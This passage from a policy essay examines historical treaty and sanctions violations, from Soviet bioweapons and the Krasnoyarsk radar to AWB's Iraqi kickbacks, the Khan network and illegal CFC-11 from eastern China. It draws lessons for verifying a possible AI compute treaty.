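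Alibek used the decree's first paragraph to order the demolition of an explosive test chamber at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The director there asked if Alibek had been drinking, and began work only after Alibek threatened to dismiss him. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, the director converted some large buildings to civilian use but went ahead with a new one for growing dangerous viruses. Davydov approved new railway cars for mobile production plants. The institutes' directors knew of the decree, but headquarters never sent it to them, so they could not act on it without further orders.

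The decree also bears on what Gorbachev knew. If he signed it on 5 May, he had formally dealt with Biopreparat's weapons work ten days before Zaikov wrote to him. But Alibek's dates are unreliable, and Gorbachev received dozens of papers a day, so he may have signed this one without reading it. Even if he read it carefully, he could have taken it for an order to disarm with a sensible reserve clause.

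In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, hosted by Alibek. The commander of the Fifteenth Directorate had refused to open any army laboratory. Alibek's staff disinfected laboratories before the visit and used up the visitors' time with slow buses, speeches and long meals. At one institute a British expert shone a torch on a dented wall and concluded that the staff had been setting off explosives. His guide said that workmen had made the dents with hammers while fitting a door. Biopreparat then reported to the military-industrial commission that the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing. Hoffman writes that the visitors left even more suspicious that a massive weapons programme existed.

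### Yeltsin's decree

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States pressed the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to admit publicly that the programme had existed. He decreed its end on 11 April 1992, and Russian diplomats later told the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped that day. The Spectator (1993), a British magazine, reported evidence that Biopreparat was not fully under the government's control. The magazine had obtained a private letter of 24 August 1992 in which the British and American foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart that they were still very concerned.

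More defectors confirmed those concerns, and in September 1992 the two Western governments got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which promised them access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. Visits to some other sites followed. But Russian negotiators wanted agreement on lists of definitions and procedures before anyone could enter a military laboratory, and they also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. By 1994 defence officials were reversing concessions that Russian diplomats had made. The talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

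Western officials and scholars disagreed about Yeltsin's part in this. Yeltsin complained that his subordinates were stonewalling him and that he could not find out what was happening. James Goodby, an American ambassador, compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said he did not run his own government. Leitenberg calls him "inept and disinterested" and says he disclaimed responsibility for the matter.

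Leitenberg's harsher view fits the evidence on appointments better. In January 1992 the officers in charge of the programme advised Yeltsin to continue it. He promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the people who ran it, but according to Leitenberg those advisers kept their posts. Yeltsin also put a general from the chemical weapons programme in charge of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. Krasner would have held Yeltsin responsible for those choices. The claim that Yeltsin was powerless would be stronger if he had tried to remove these officers and failed.

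Washington generally gave Yeltsin the benefit of the doubt. Until 1995 it said, in effect, in its published assessments of Russian compliance that he wanted to end the programme but faced obstruction. This allowed the United States to accuse Russia of violations without accusing its president. President Clinton and his officials appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, as their predecessors had appealed to Gorbachev. A former official in the Bush administration told Alibek that American and British leaders had kept Pasechnik's revelations quiet because a public quarrel might weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms agreements. Alibek thought this discretion gave Biopreparat two more years to develop weapons.

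It was sensible to begin by assuming that Yeltsin wanted to comply, since he would then have been the West's best ally. But the American assessment changed little even as years passed with no dismissals and no visits to the military laboratories. The claim that Yeltsin lacked control protected him from blame and required nothing of him, much like the plea of ignorance in the audit model. Western governments could have asked him for things clearly within his power, such as replacing a named general by a certain date. They might then have learned within months whether he was unable or unwilling to comply.

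Foreign money achieved more at the civilian sites. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities to peaceful work, and in return Western staff gained access to them. Leitenberg says this gave assurance that the sites were doing legitimate research and business. The scientists had lost most of their income, so they had good reason to cooperate, whatever Moscow wanted. The army's laboratories were still not part of the arrangement.

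### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Gorbachev's government dealt very differently with a violation that satellites could photograph. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited Soviet and American defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence. In the summer of 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

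Soviet diplomats said that the radar would track objects in space. After Gorbachev took office in 1985, they offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation. He blamed the military for the choice of site and said that the political leadership had taken four years to learn the truth.

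Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, find this unbelievable. They cite a 1993 article in which Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov write that the Defence Ministry, the ministry for radio electronics and the military-industrial commission jointly proposed the site and the Politburo approved it. Andrei Gromyko, then foreign minister, reportedly knew about the programme throughout. In November 1987, nearly two years before his speech, Shevardnadze and the heads of the Defence Ministry and the KGB signed a memorandum on how to answer the American accusations.

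Former Soviet officials say the government first considered building the radar at Norilsk, a far northern site that the treaty would have allowed. Frozen ground would have made it difficult and expensive to build there, and the remote location would have made it hard to run. They say the leaders knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. This account is somewhat convenient for them, since saving money is a more acceptable motive than preparing a forbidden missile defence. American defence officials rejected the account and thought the site was ideal for directing such a defence, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar was poorly suited to that purpose.

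The evidence that the Politburo approved the site is fairly strong, because the participants who reported it were admitting that their own government had knowingly broken the treaty. The case against Gorbachev and Shevardnadze is more circumstantial. The 1987 memorandum shows that Shevardnadze helped to defend the radar, but it doesn't show what the army had told him about it. Koch and colleagues note that neither man seems to have used the space-tracking story in private talks with American leaders, which suggests that they didn't believe it. Gorbachev had plenty of warning in any case. Porfirenko lists a letter about the radar that President Reagan sent him in August 1986.

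Shevardnadze had an obvious motive for blaming the army, since this let him admit the breach without implicating Gorbachev. His listeners could not check the claim in 1989, because the November 1987 memorandum did not appear online until 2010 and the article by Savelyev and Detinov came out four years after the speech.

The United States had insisted for six years that it would accept nothing less than the dismantling of the radar. It never imposed a penalty for the radar, and in December 1987 it signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, months after Reagan had called compliance with past agreements essential for new ones. In March 1990 the Central Committee passed a resolution to demolish the radar. Koch and colleagues credit this outcome to American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations. In the same months, members of the Central Committee were helping to conceal the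 biological programme.

Gorbachev could therefore overrule the Defence Ministry, which makes it harder to believe that he was helpless over biological weapons. The two violations also differed in what foreigners could check. Satellites could watch a radar the size of a large building being dismantled, so giving it up earned credit abroad. Closing a laboratory inside a working institute would have earned little credit without inspections, and inspections would have revealed more than ten years of cheating.

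### Three divisions for the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris in November 1990, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. One of its aims was to prevent a surprise attack (Lippert 2025, *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*). Around the time it was signed, Western governments learned that the Soviet armed forces had transferred three motorised infantry divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops. Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover these divisions or the navy's own infantry, because the negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks.

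All the other signatories rejected this reading and held that the treaty counted every tank on land in the area, whichever service owned it. The dispute was over wording, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected. The Soviet military relabelled the divisions and defended the new label, but did not hide them or deny that they existed.

A rogue commander could not have moved three divisions to another service, because that takes orders from the Defence Ministry and the General Staff. Both defended the transfer. It is less clear whether Gorbachev understood the manoeuvre when he signed the treaty. He knew within a few months, because Western leaders complained to him directly and his government argued the army's case in the talks. In May 1991 he sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington to discuss it. Even if the transfer began without his approval, it became government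 policy in early 1991.

The United States delayed ratification until the two sides had settled the matter. The coastal troops and naval infantry could keep their equipment, but the Soviet Union pledged on 14 June 1991 to cut the same amount, about 3,700 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, from its other forces. The Soviet government did not have to admit that its interpretation had been wrong, and nobody had to establish who had approved the transfer. The other parties could count the equipment, so they did not need to know what Gorbachev had intended.

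A similar settlement might work for an AI treaty if an army claimed that its data centres were exempt from a limit on computing capacity. The other parties could let the army keep its chips and require equal cuts elsewhere. A dispute over a finished model would be much harder to settle, because cuts elsewhere would not undo its training.

### What survives, and when it opens

Katayev's papers became available to researchers more than ten years after the events they describe. Hoffman published his translations in 2010, twenty years after Yazov's memorandum, and Leitenberg obtained his Central Committee documents in 2006. Even these delays were unusually short, because the Soviet government, which would have kept the papers secret, had collapsed. When Baker had to decide in May 1990 how far to trust Shevardnadze, he had a defector's account and Shevardnadze's own word.

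Katayev's papers are also one official's selection. He worked mainly on missiles, and Porfirenko lists far more folders on nuclear arms talks than on biological weapons. Katayev joined the Central Committee staff in 1974, about three years after it had approved the biological programme, so his files are a poor source for the reasons behind that decision. An account based on them will also tend to describe arguments between ministries in Moscow, because he attended those, and the files cannot replace the records of the Fifteenth Directorate.

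*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists notice about Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their warning that "large gaps" remain after some 900 pages. They could not definitively establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. Much of what they do know came from defectors and retired scientists, few of whom had ever attended a meeting of the leadership. Documents on the biological programme are most reliable for dates and signatures, while only witnesses such as Alibek could report that a man who signed a statement did not believe it.

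Foreign governments can create some of this evidence themselves by writing to the leader. Katayev's collection includes a message to Gorbachev from the British prime minister, John Major, dated 5 April 1991, with an addition on the Soviet biological programme. It also includes Reagan's 1986 letter about the radar. Such letters cannot prove what a leader knew before he received them, but after that he can hardly claim that nobody told him. The government that sent the letter has its own copy, so it does not have to wait for an archive to open.

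## Inquiries and trials of firms, and the governments that looked away

Courts and commissions of inquiry can examine a breach within a few years, long before most archives open, and some can force a company to hand over its emails, so they are often the best source on firms. But the government that sets up an inquiry also decides whom it may investigate, and may exclude its own conduct.

### Payments to Iraq under Oil-for-Food

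After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661. It required every state to stop its nationals from trading with Iraq or making funds available to the Iraqi government, with exceptions for medicine and some food. The resolution bound all UN members, though it was not a treaty. From 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Iraq could spend the money on food, medicine and other essential goods, and it chose its own suppliers.

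In 2004 the UN set up the Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. According to its report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), Iraq made $1.8 billion in illicit income from the programme, about $1.55 billion of it from suppliers of goods. Iraq demanded fees that it described as transport or after-sales costs, and suppliers could raise their prices so that the UN account repaid them. The committee found such payments on the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq.

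It did not accuse all of them of cheating, because an agent might have paid without the company's knowledge. Some suppliers told the committee that employees or agents in Iraq had acted without authorisation. Others disputed the evidence, said they had believed the fees were legitimate expenses, or admitted paying and called it a cost of doing business with Iraq. A company's head office can therefore be in the same position as the hypothetical president, with the same reasons not to ask.

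### The Australian wheat exporter

The largest supplier was AWB, formerly the Australian Wheat Board. It was a government body until 1 July 1999, when it became a company owned by wheat growers but kept its legal monopoly on bulk exports of Australian wheat. That month it agreed to pay for transport inside Iraq. By 2003 it had paid $221.7 million to Alia, a Jordanian company that provided no transport in Iraq and passed the money to Iraq's government after deducting a commission. The fee rose from about $12 per tonne in 1999 to between $45 and $56 from 2001. AWB had little reason to resist the increase, since it could recover the money from the UN account and it kept a market that brought in over $2.3 billion during the programme.

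Australian officials heard about the payments early. The chair's minority report in the Australian Senate's *Work undertaken by the Australian Federal Police's Oil for Food Taskforce* (2015) summarizes these warnings best. In late 1999 Canada's mission to the UN reported that Iraq had asked the Canadian Wheat Board to deposit $700,000 in a Jordanian bank account and said that AWB already had such an arrangement. Felicity Johnston, a UN customs officer, asked an Australian diplomat to check with AWB. AWB's government relations officer called the allegation "bullshit", the Australian mission passed on the denial, and the UN dropped the matter.

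In 2000 AWB wrote twice to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade about delays in unloading its ships. It first proposed a trust account that would reward Iraq for unloading faster, and the department replied that this would violate the sanctions. In October it asked about a commercial arrangement with Jordanian trucking companies, and three days later the department said it had no legal objection. Terence Cole, the former judge who later investigated AWB for the Australian government, concluded that AWB had mainly wanted a letter to justify the fees it was already paying.

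In June 2003 an American trade group, US Wheat Associates, complained that AWB had inflated its prices to pay kickbacks. The Australian government told its ambassador in Washington to raise concerns that "unfounded claims" would harm AWB's reputation. The journalists David Marr and Marian Wilkinson, cited by the Senate committee's chair, found that AWB's executives based their denials on an internal investigation run by lawyers, then gave the same material to the government.

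The department and the UN offices could each assume that another was scrutinizing AWB's contracts. The department checked the paperwork for every contract and issued the export permits, but considered itself a "post box". Its officials confirmed that the goods were of a permitted kind and left the price to UN customs experts, who approved all the contracts. The UN's lawyers had concluded that payments to Alia needed approval from the Security Council's sanctions committee. The UN warned Iraq about this, but Volcker's committee found no indication that anyone warned the suppliers.

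### What Cole could and could not decide

In October 2005 Volcker's committee concluded that it could not prove AWB had known where the trucking company Alia sent the money. Thirteen months later Cole found that AWB had known. The findings probably differed because the committee worked from the documents AWB made available, while Cole could compel evidence. An internal email from October 2000 confirmed that Alia had received its fees in full and had paid Iraq's grain board. In March 2001 AWB refused to pay a port fee of 50 US cents per tonne because the fee was illegal, although the company had already agreed to a trucking fee roughly ninety times as large.

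Cole also found no evidence that Prime Minister John Howard or three other ministers "were ever informed about or acquired knowledge of" AWB's activities, according to Business News, an Australian outlet. He found no evidence that the department had turned a blind eye either. But the opposition politician Maria Vamvakinou, in *Report of the Inquiry into Certain Australian Companies*, quotes Cole as writing that the department "did very little" about the allegations it received. She counts about 35 warnings to ministers. Howard, in remarks in the government archive PM Transcripts, said the findings had destroyed the case against his colleagues.

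These findings are narrow because the government had asked Cole whether certain companies, and people associated with them, might have broken Australian law, as the Parliament of Australia records. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2006), a partisan critic of the government, Cole therefore considered it "immaterial" whether ministers or officials should have known. The Age, as relayed by the news site Crikey, reported that the foreign minister, Alexander Downer, said "of course" he would have read the UN's warnings. A minister who reads an allegation and then a denial can truthfully say that he never learned of a breach. Resolution 661 obliged Australia to prevent such payments, so other states needed to know whether the department had done enough, but nobody had asked Cole to decide that.

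Cole recommended that investigators look into 12 people, according to the NZ Herald. His power to compel evidence had let him establish the facts quickly, but prosecutors could not use that evidence, so the police had to collect it again. A police taskforce examined about 900,000 pages, but everyone Cole had named declined a formal interview, and much of the other evidence was abroad. In 2009 an outside barrister advised that the chances of success did not justify the resources a prosecution would need, and the police dropped the investigation. The corporate regulator obtained civil penalties against some of those it pursued.

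The inquiry also exposed a gap in Australian law. Cole recommended that Parliament make it a clear offence to breach a UN sanction that Australia had agreed to uphold. Parliament did so in 2007, seventeen years after Resolution 661.

### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

West German officials had more precise information about Imhausen-Chemie, a private company that Libya paid to help build a poison gas plant at Rabta in the 1980s. No treaty then banned Libya from having chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, but the company broke West German law by exporting equipment without a licence. Prosecutors later also accused its head of evading tax.

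In February 1989 the West German government gave its parliament a chronology of the warnings it had received. Senator Jesse Helms (1989) presented a condensed version to the US Senate in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*. He counted 24 reports on Libyan chemical weapons by the BND, the foreign intelligence service, between April 1980 and 1 January 1989. The first mentioned East and West German experts. The embassy in Moscow named Imhausen in a report dated July 1984, and reported that a state-owned firm was also taking part. The chronology lists that report after one from December 1984, so it may date from 1985.

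Finance minister Gerhard Stoltenberg defended the government's inaction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*, he said the early reports had been too vague to justify legal measures, and that the BND had "emphatically urged" the government not to investigate Imhausen publicly because this would compromise its sources.

The chronology partly supports him. The BND placed Libya's weapons work near Abu Khammash in 1983, at the Tajura nuclear research centre in 1986, and at Rabta only in 1987. But in August 1987 it confirmed from satellite pictures that the Rabta plant was most likely a weapons factory, and on 18 May 1988 the American embassy named Imhausen in a note to the government. By then the need to protect sources was a better excuse for not acting than vague intelligence, but the government could still have warned the company privately or delayed its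 shipments on other grounds.

According to the chronology, Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard of the matter on 20 October 1988. Helms reported an allegation that Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher did not learn of the American note of May 1988 until 16 January 1989. Helms inferred that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters, and he pointed out that nobody had been censured for the delay. His inference is plausible but unproven, since officials who thought the note routine would also have left it in a file. Either way, Kohl could have been unaware of the matter before October 1988 even though the state had been collecting reports for eight years.

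His government's conduct after the briefing is harder to excuse. On 18 November the BND reported to the Chancellery that Imhausen had supplied components and chemicals for Rabta. Early in January 1989, after The New York Times ran the story on its front page, finance officials cleared the company in an initial inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*. Within days, government sources conceded that German firms had helped Libya. The BND had also reported that Imhausen moved documents to a neighbouring country in spring 1988 in response to an earlier newspaper article, so the delay had given the company time to remove evidence.

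Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the company's head, had claimed not to know where Libya was. He then admitted his firm's role, according to a report in the magazine Stern cited in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *West German Firm Admits Role in Helping Build Libyan Plant*. Police arrested him in May 1989, and in June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison. That November parliament made it a crime for Germans, at home or abroad, to help develop or produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In 1992 it allowed customs investigators to intercept telephone calls and post when they suspected someone of planning a serious export offence.

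The trial of one businessman left the role of Salzgitter, a state-owned steel and engineering group, less clear. The BND reported that Salzgitter had supplied a plan of the plant, and Helms claimed that 45 Salzgitter engineers had designed the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *German Firm Reportedly Knew Libya Toxic Gas Plan* (1989) relayed a report by Stern that a Salzgitter subsidiary had known the plant's purpose when it sold the plans. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, later asked whether a Salzgitter manager had been in touch with the BND about the exports, but their question is not evidence that he had.

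The new laws did not end the trade. In October 1996 the Bundestag's intelligence oversight commission discussed recent attempts by German firms to illegally send equipment for making chemical weapons to Libya through Belgium. It unanimously found no evidence of BND complicity.

### Magnets for a Pakistani laboratory

In February 1996 the Washington Times revealed that a Chinese company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta in Pakistan. Such magnets are parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. According to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, the seller was the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, and the sale apparently violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined in 1992. The treaty lets members supply specialised nuclear equipment to countries like Pakistan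 only if international inspectors can monitor the material made with it.

Bill Gertz, the reporter who broke the story, puts the price of the firm's sale at $70,000 in an account published by the Hoover Institution. Such a small sum makes it easier to believe the leaders in Beijing, who insisted when American diplomats confronted them that they had not heard of the sale.

Their claim mattered under American law because one of the statutes that would have cut off trade finance applied to a country that had "willfully" helped another to acquire nuclear weapons. On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it had no evidence of willful help and would not impose sanctions. In return, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, the two governments had negotiated for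 four months, and China did not admit the sale.

Gertz accused the White House of ensuring that the State Department found no violation. Members of Congress were also dissatisfied, and later that year they extended the trade finance law to cover the wilful acts of companies and individuals as well as countries. American exporters had wanted the loans to continue, so the administration had a commercial reason to accept the Chinese account.

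Some later judgements placed less blame on Beijing. At a 2001 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, one contributor called the magnets the best example of a sale whose sellers might not need or want high-level approval. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents, suggested as a possible explanation that the central authorities could not always control events as China's market economy grew more complex. It noted that the government had not declassified any intelligence reports on the subject.

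Other evidence weakens the leaders' claim. The corporation had been a government ministry until 1988 and still had official responsibilities for the nuclear industry. China had probably given Pakistan a nuclear weapon design in the early 1980s, which is hard to imagine without approval from the top. In October 1996 the Washington Times reported that, according to the CIA, the same seller had supplied Pakistan with a special furnace, and that such a deal had probably needed senior approval. This does not prove that anyone senior approved the magnets, but it makes the claim uncertain enough that accepting it was mostly a diplomatic decision.

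That decision may still have been sensible. Washington had asked nothing of Yeltsin in return for its patience, but this time it got a public promise that China's leaders were answerable for. In 1997 China issued regulations on nuclear exports, and the United States then allowed American companies to sell it nuclear power equipment, so Chinese leaders had something to lose if another company embarrassed them. The settlement did not help establish who had approved the first sale, because the promise took the place of a public investigation.

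### The Khan network

The laboratory that received the magnets was named after its director, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, whom many Pakistanis regarded as a national hero for his part in the country's nuclear programme. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign dealers supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. By some estimates, Libya agreed to pay $100 million or more. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the sales did not violate its treaty obligations, but the three buyers were members and had promised not to seek nuclear weapons.

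Pakistan's government had several warnings. General Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in 1998 and took power a year later, wrote in his memoirs that in 1999 he received a report about North Korean nuclear experts at the laboratory, and that Khan denied it. Musharraf removed him as director in 2001 but kept him as an adviser. In September 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, showed Musharraf drawings of Pakistani centrifuges that Khan had sold. In October Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya renounced its weapons programme and began giving its documents and equipment to foreign inspectors.

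On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, taking full responsibility and saying that the government had never authorised his activities. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan refused to let American officials or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, question him directly, though it passed on answers to some of their questions. Pakistan shielded Khan, but its leniency alone would not make his sales acts of the state.

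The confession is weak evidence about what the army knew. Khan depended on Musharraf for his freedom, so he had reason to clear the government whether or not it had approved the sales. By 2008 he had reason to blame it, because he was trying to end his house arrest and restore his reputation. He said that year that he had confessed under pressure, that the army had supervised a flight that took centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, and that Musharraf must have consented. Musharraf denied it.

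The strongest argument that the army knew of Khan's dealings concerns North Korea, because Pakistan bought missiles there. In a September 2009 television interview, summarised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011), Khan said that Musharraf had sent him and a senior air officer to North Korea in 1999 to buy 200 missiles. If so, Musharraf, then the army chief, knew that Khan was dealing with the North Koreans, though he may not have known that centrifuges were going to North Korea. The army also guarded the laboratory, so officers ought to have noticed large crates leaving it. But Khan was unusually free from audits and could travel widely, and dealers in other countries made many of the parts for Libya.

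Any official involvement in Khan's sales may have differed by customer. A deal with North Korea could have served the Pakistani army's need for missiles, while much of the Libyan contract looks like private business. American officials said in 2004 that they had no evidence against Musharraf's government, but they needed his help in the war in Afghanistan. Khan died in 2021, and no court or commission has examined the generals in public.

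Inspectors could still answer some questions without A. Q. Khan. They had found traces of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge parts in Iran, which might have meant that Iran had made the material. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA old centrifuge parts for comparison, and the traces largely matched those on the Pakistani parts. Pakistan would never hand over a witness, but it was willing to provide the parts because inspectors could not learn from them who had ordered the sales.

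Other governments also protected members of the network. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files on three Swiss engineers, a father and two sons, who had worked for both Khan and the CIA. They later received prison sentences no longer than the time they had already spent in custody. The Swiss case, like the BND's advice not to investigate Imhausen publicly, suggests that governments may avoid a trial because it can expose how they learned about the crime. The audit model leaves out this motive.

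### What ended the toleration

| Case | Rule | What forced the government to act | What happened to those responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWB | Security Council resolution binding on every UN member | The UN's 2005 inquiry, based largely on Iraqi records | Civil penalties, and no criminal trial |
| Imhausen-Chemie | West German export law, with no treaty against possession | American pressure and a front-page newspaper story | Five years in prison for the company's head |
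| Ring magnets | The NPT, which China had joined | A leak to a newspaper and the threat of American sanctions | No known punishment |
| Khan network | The NPT for the buyers, but no treaty binding Pakistan | A seized ship, American evidence and Libya's disclosures | A pardon and five years of house arrest |

None of the home governments in these cases first acted against the violator because of its own discoveries. West Germany had the most information and waited longest. Private warnings seem to have achieved little. By Helms's count, the United States sent Bonn seven diplomatic notes and gave it three intelligence briefings, but officials did not publicly concede that German firms had helped until about two weeks after the front-page story. Publicity and the threat of sanctions gave governments more to lose by doing nothing, which fits the audit model's threshold for looking away.

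The cases are a biased sample because they are famous for having been exposed by outsiders. A government that quietly stopped an illegal shipment on its own initiative would have attracted much less attention. The cases show that private warnings can fail for years, but not how often such warnings work.

In two cases the decisive evidence came from the buyer. Iraqi ministries had recorded what each supplier paid, and those records reached Volcker's committee after the American-led invasion of 2003. Libya gave up its centrifuges and papers that identified its suppliers. Under an AI treaty, investigators of a smuggled shipment of chips might likewise learn more from the buyer than from the dealer's own government. Treaty partners could offer lenient treatment to buyers who hand over their records. But Iraq and Libya both had strong reasons to cooperate, because Iraq's government had fallen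 and Libya wanted an end to sanctions.

The strength of the international rule explains little about the punishment. No treaty covered Hippenstiel-Imhausen's unlicensed exports, but he received the longest prison sentence because West German law already made them a crime. He was also convenient to prosecute, as he owned a private firm that the government could disown. Resolution 661 was binding on Australia, but Australian law did not clearly make a breach an offence.

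### Why a state-linked firm is such good cover

A state-linked firm can benefit from the government's credibility while remaining legally separate from it. AWB had been a government board for sixty years when the payments began. Australian diplomats routinely passed its denials on to the UN, and an ambassador defended its reputation in Washington. After the scandal broke, ministers could point out that AWB was a private company that had deceived them. Both positions were largely true, and together they protected AWB for about six years and the government afterwards.

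The sale of ring magnets gave China's leaders a similar advantage. The seller was close enough to the government to deal with a foreign weapons laboratory, but separate enough for the leaders to say that they had not known. Denying knowledge would have been much harder if the ministry of defence had ordered the sale. To show that the sale was legally an act of the state, accusers would also have needed evidence that the state had instructed the seller, and only Chinese officials could supply it.

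The government may also benefit from a violation. Australian wheat growers depended on the Iraqi market, and Pakistan's army needed both Khan's laboratory and North Korea's missiles. Such a government can tolerate a violation without approving it, by accepting a denial, as Canberra did, or by moving the person responsible to another post, as Musharraf did with Khan.

A government has no such legal distance from its own army units, and a private firm cannot rely on officials to vouch for it in the same way. Imhausen is a partial exception, because West German officials cleared it in January 1989 although it was private. But the clearance lasted only days, and the officials never argued that the firm's reputation was a national interest.

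The same link gives treaty partners a reason to expect more of the government. In 1999 the Canadians accused a company to which the Australian parliament had granted a legal monopoly. The government might have exposed the payments within months by asking who was unloading the wheat in Iraq and whose trucks they were using.

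## Atmospheric measurement of illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

In the 2010s, firms in eastern China broke the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. The first public evidence came from instruments thousands of kilometres away, whereas defectors, archives, or a buyer's records exposed many of the breaches described earlier. China had joined the treaty in 1991, and no published evidence suggests that its leaders ordered or wanted the breach. This makes it the clearest known case of firms breaking a treaty that their government had accepted.

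CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers once used it widely as a refrigerant and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it for these uses by 2010.

### A decline that slowed

After production ended, the only large source of CFC-11 should have been old foam and equipment, which leak the gas slowly. Ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 1.7% of the gas each year, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 57.5 years. If the amount in the air falls by less than that 1.7%, emissions are making up the difference.

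Montzka, Dutton and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing about three-quarters.

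Their fuller model averaged the slightly earlier years 2014 to 2016 and gave a smaller rise. It estimated emissions at 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year, up from 54,000 ± 3,000 in 2002–2012. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The margins are one standard deviation, so each true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within them.

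Changing winds, rather than rising emissions, might have caused part of the slowdown by carrying less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. Simulations suggested that this could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Winds could not explain all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%. Most CFC-11 escapes in the north, and the difference did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions.

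Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Demolishing old buildings might have released more gas, but the rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years to explain the emissions, and emissions from the United States, where demolition should have had an early effect, were falling.

The researchers' best clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, high autumn readings of CFC-11 there began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This narrowed the search to eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

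### Two stations downwind of China

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations record a spike above the background level when the wind blows from a polluting area. The researchers used computer models that simulate how plumes travel, based on weather data, to work out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the spikes, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

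Rigby and colleagues found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China. Dividing 7,000 by the global increase of 13,000 tonnes a year gives 54%, with a margin of about 31 percentage points if the errors in the two figures are independent.

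The best estimate is still that eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global increase. If winds had caused half of the apparent increase, eastern China would have accounted for all of the real one, but a later analysis that corrected for the weather again put the global increase at about 13,000 tonnes. The source of the other 6,000 tonnes or so a year is unknown. The two stations give reliable readings only for an eastern part of China where about 35% of its people live, so these emissions could have come from further west or from a country with no station nearby.

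### What the foam makers admitted

The air measurements could not show which firms were using the banned gas or why. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, identified firms and their reasons. According to the news agency UPI (2018), EIA staff searched online and found 25 factories that made foam or sold the ingredients. They spoke to owners or operators at 21, and 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that these 18 companies were in ten provinces and calculates that use on the scale they described could explain most of the unexpected emissions.

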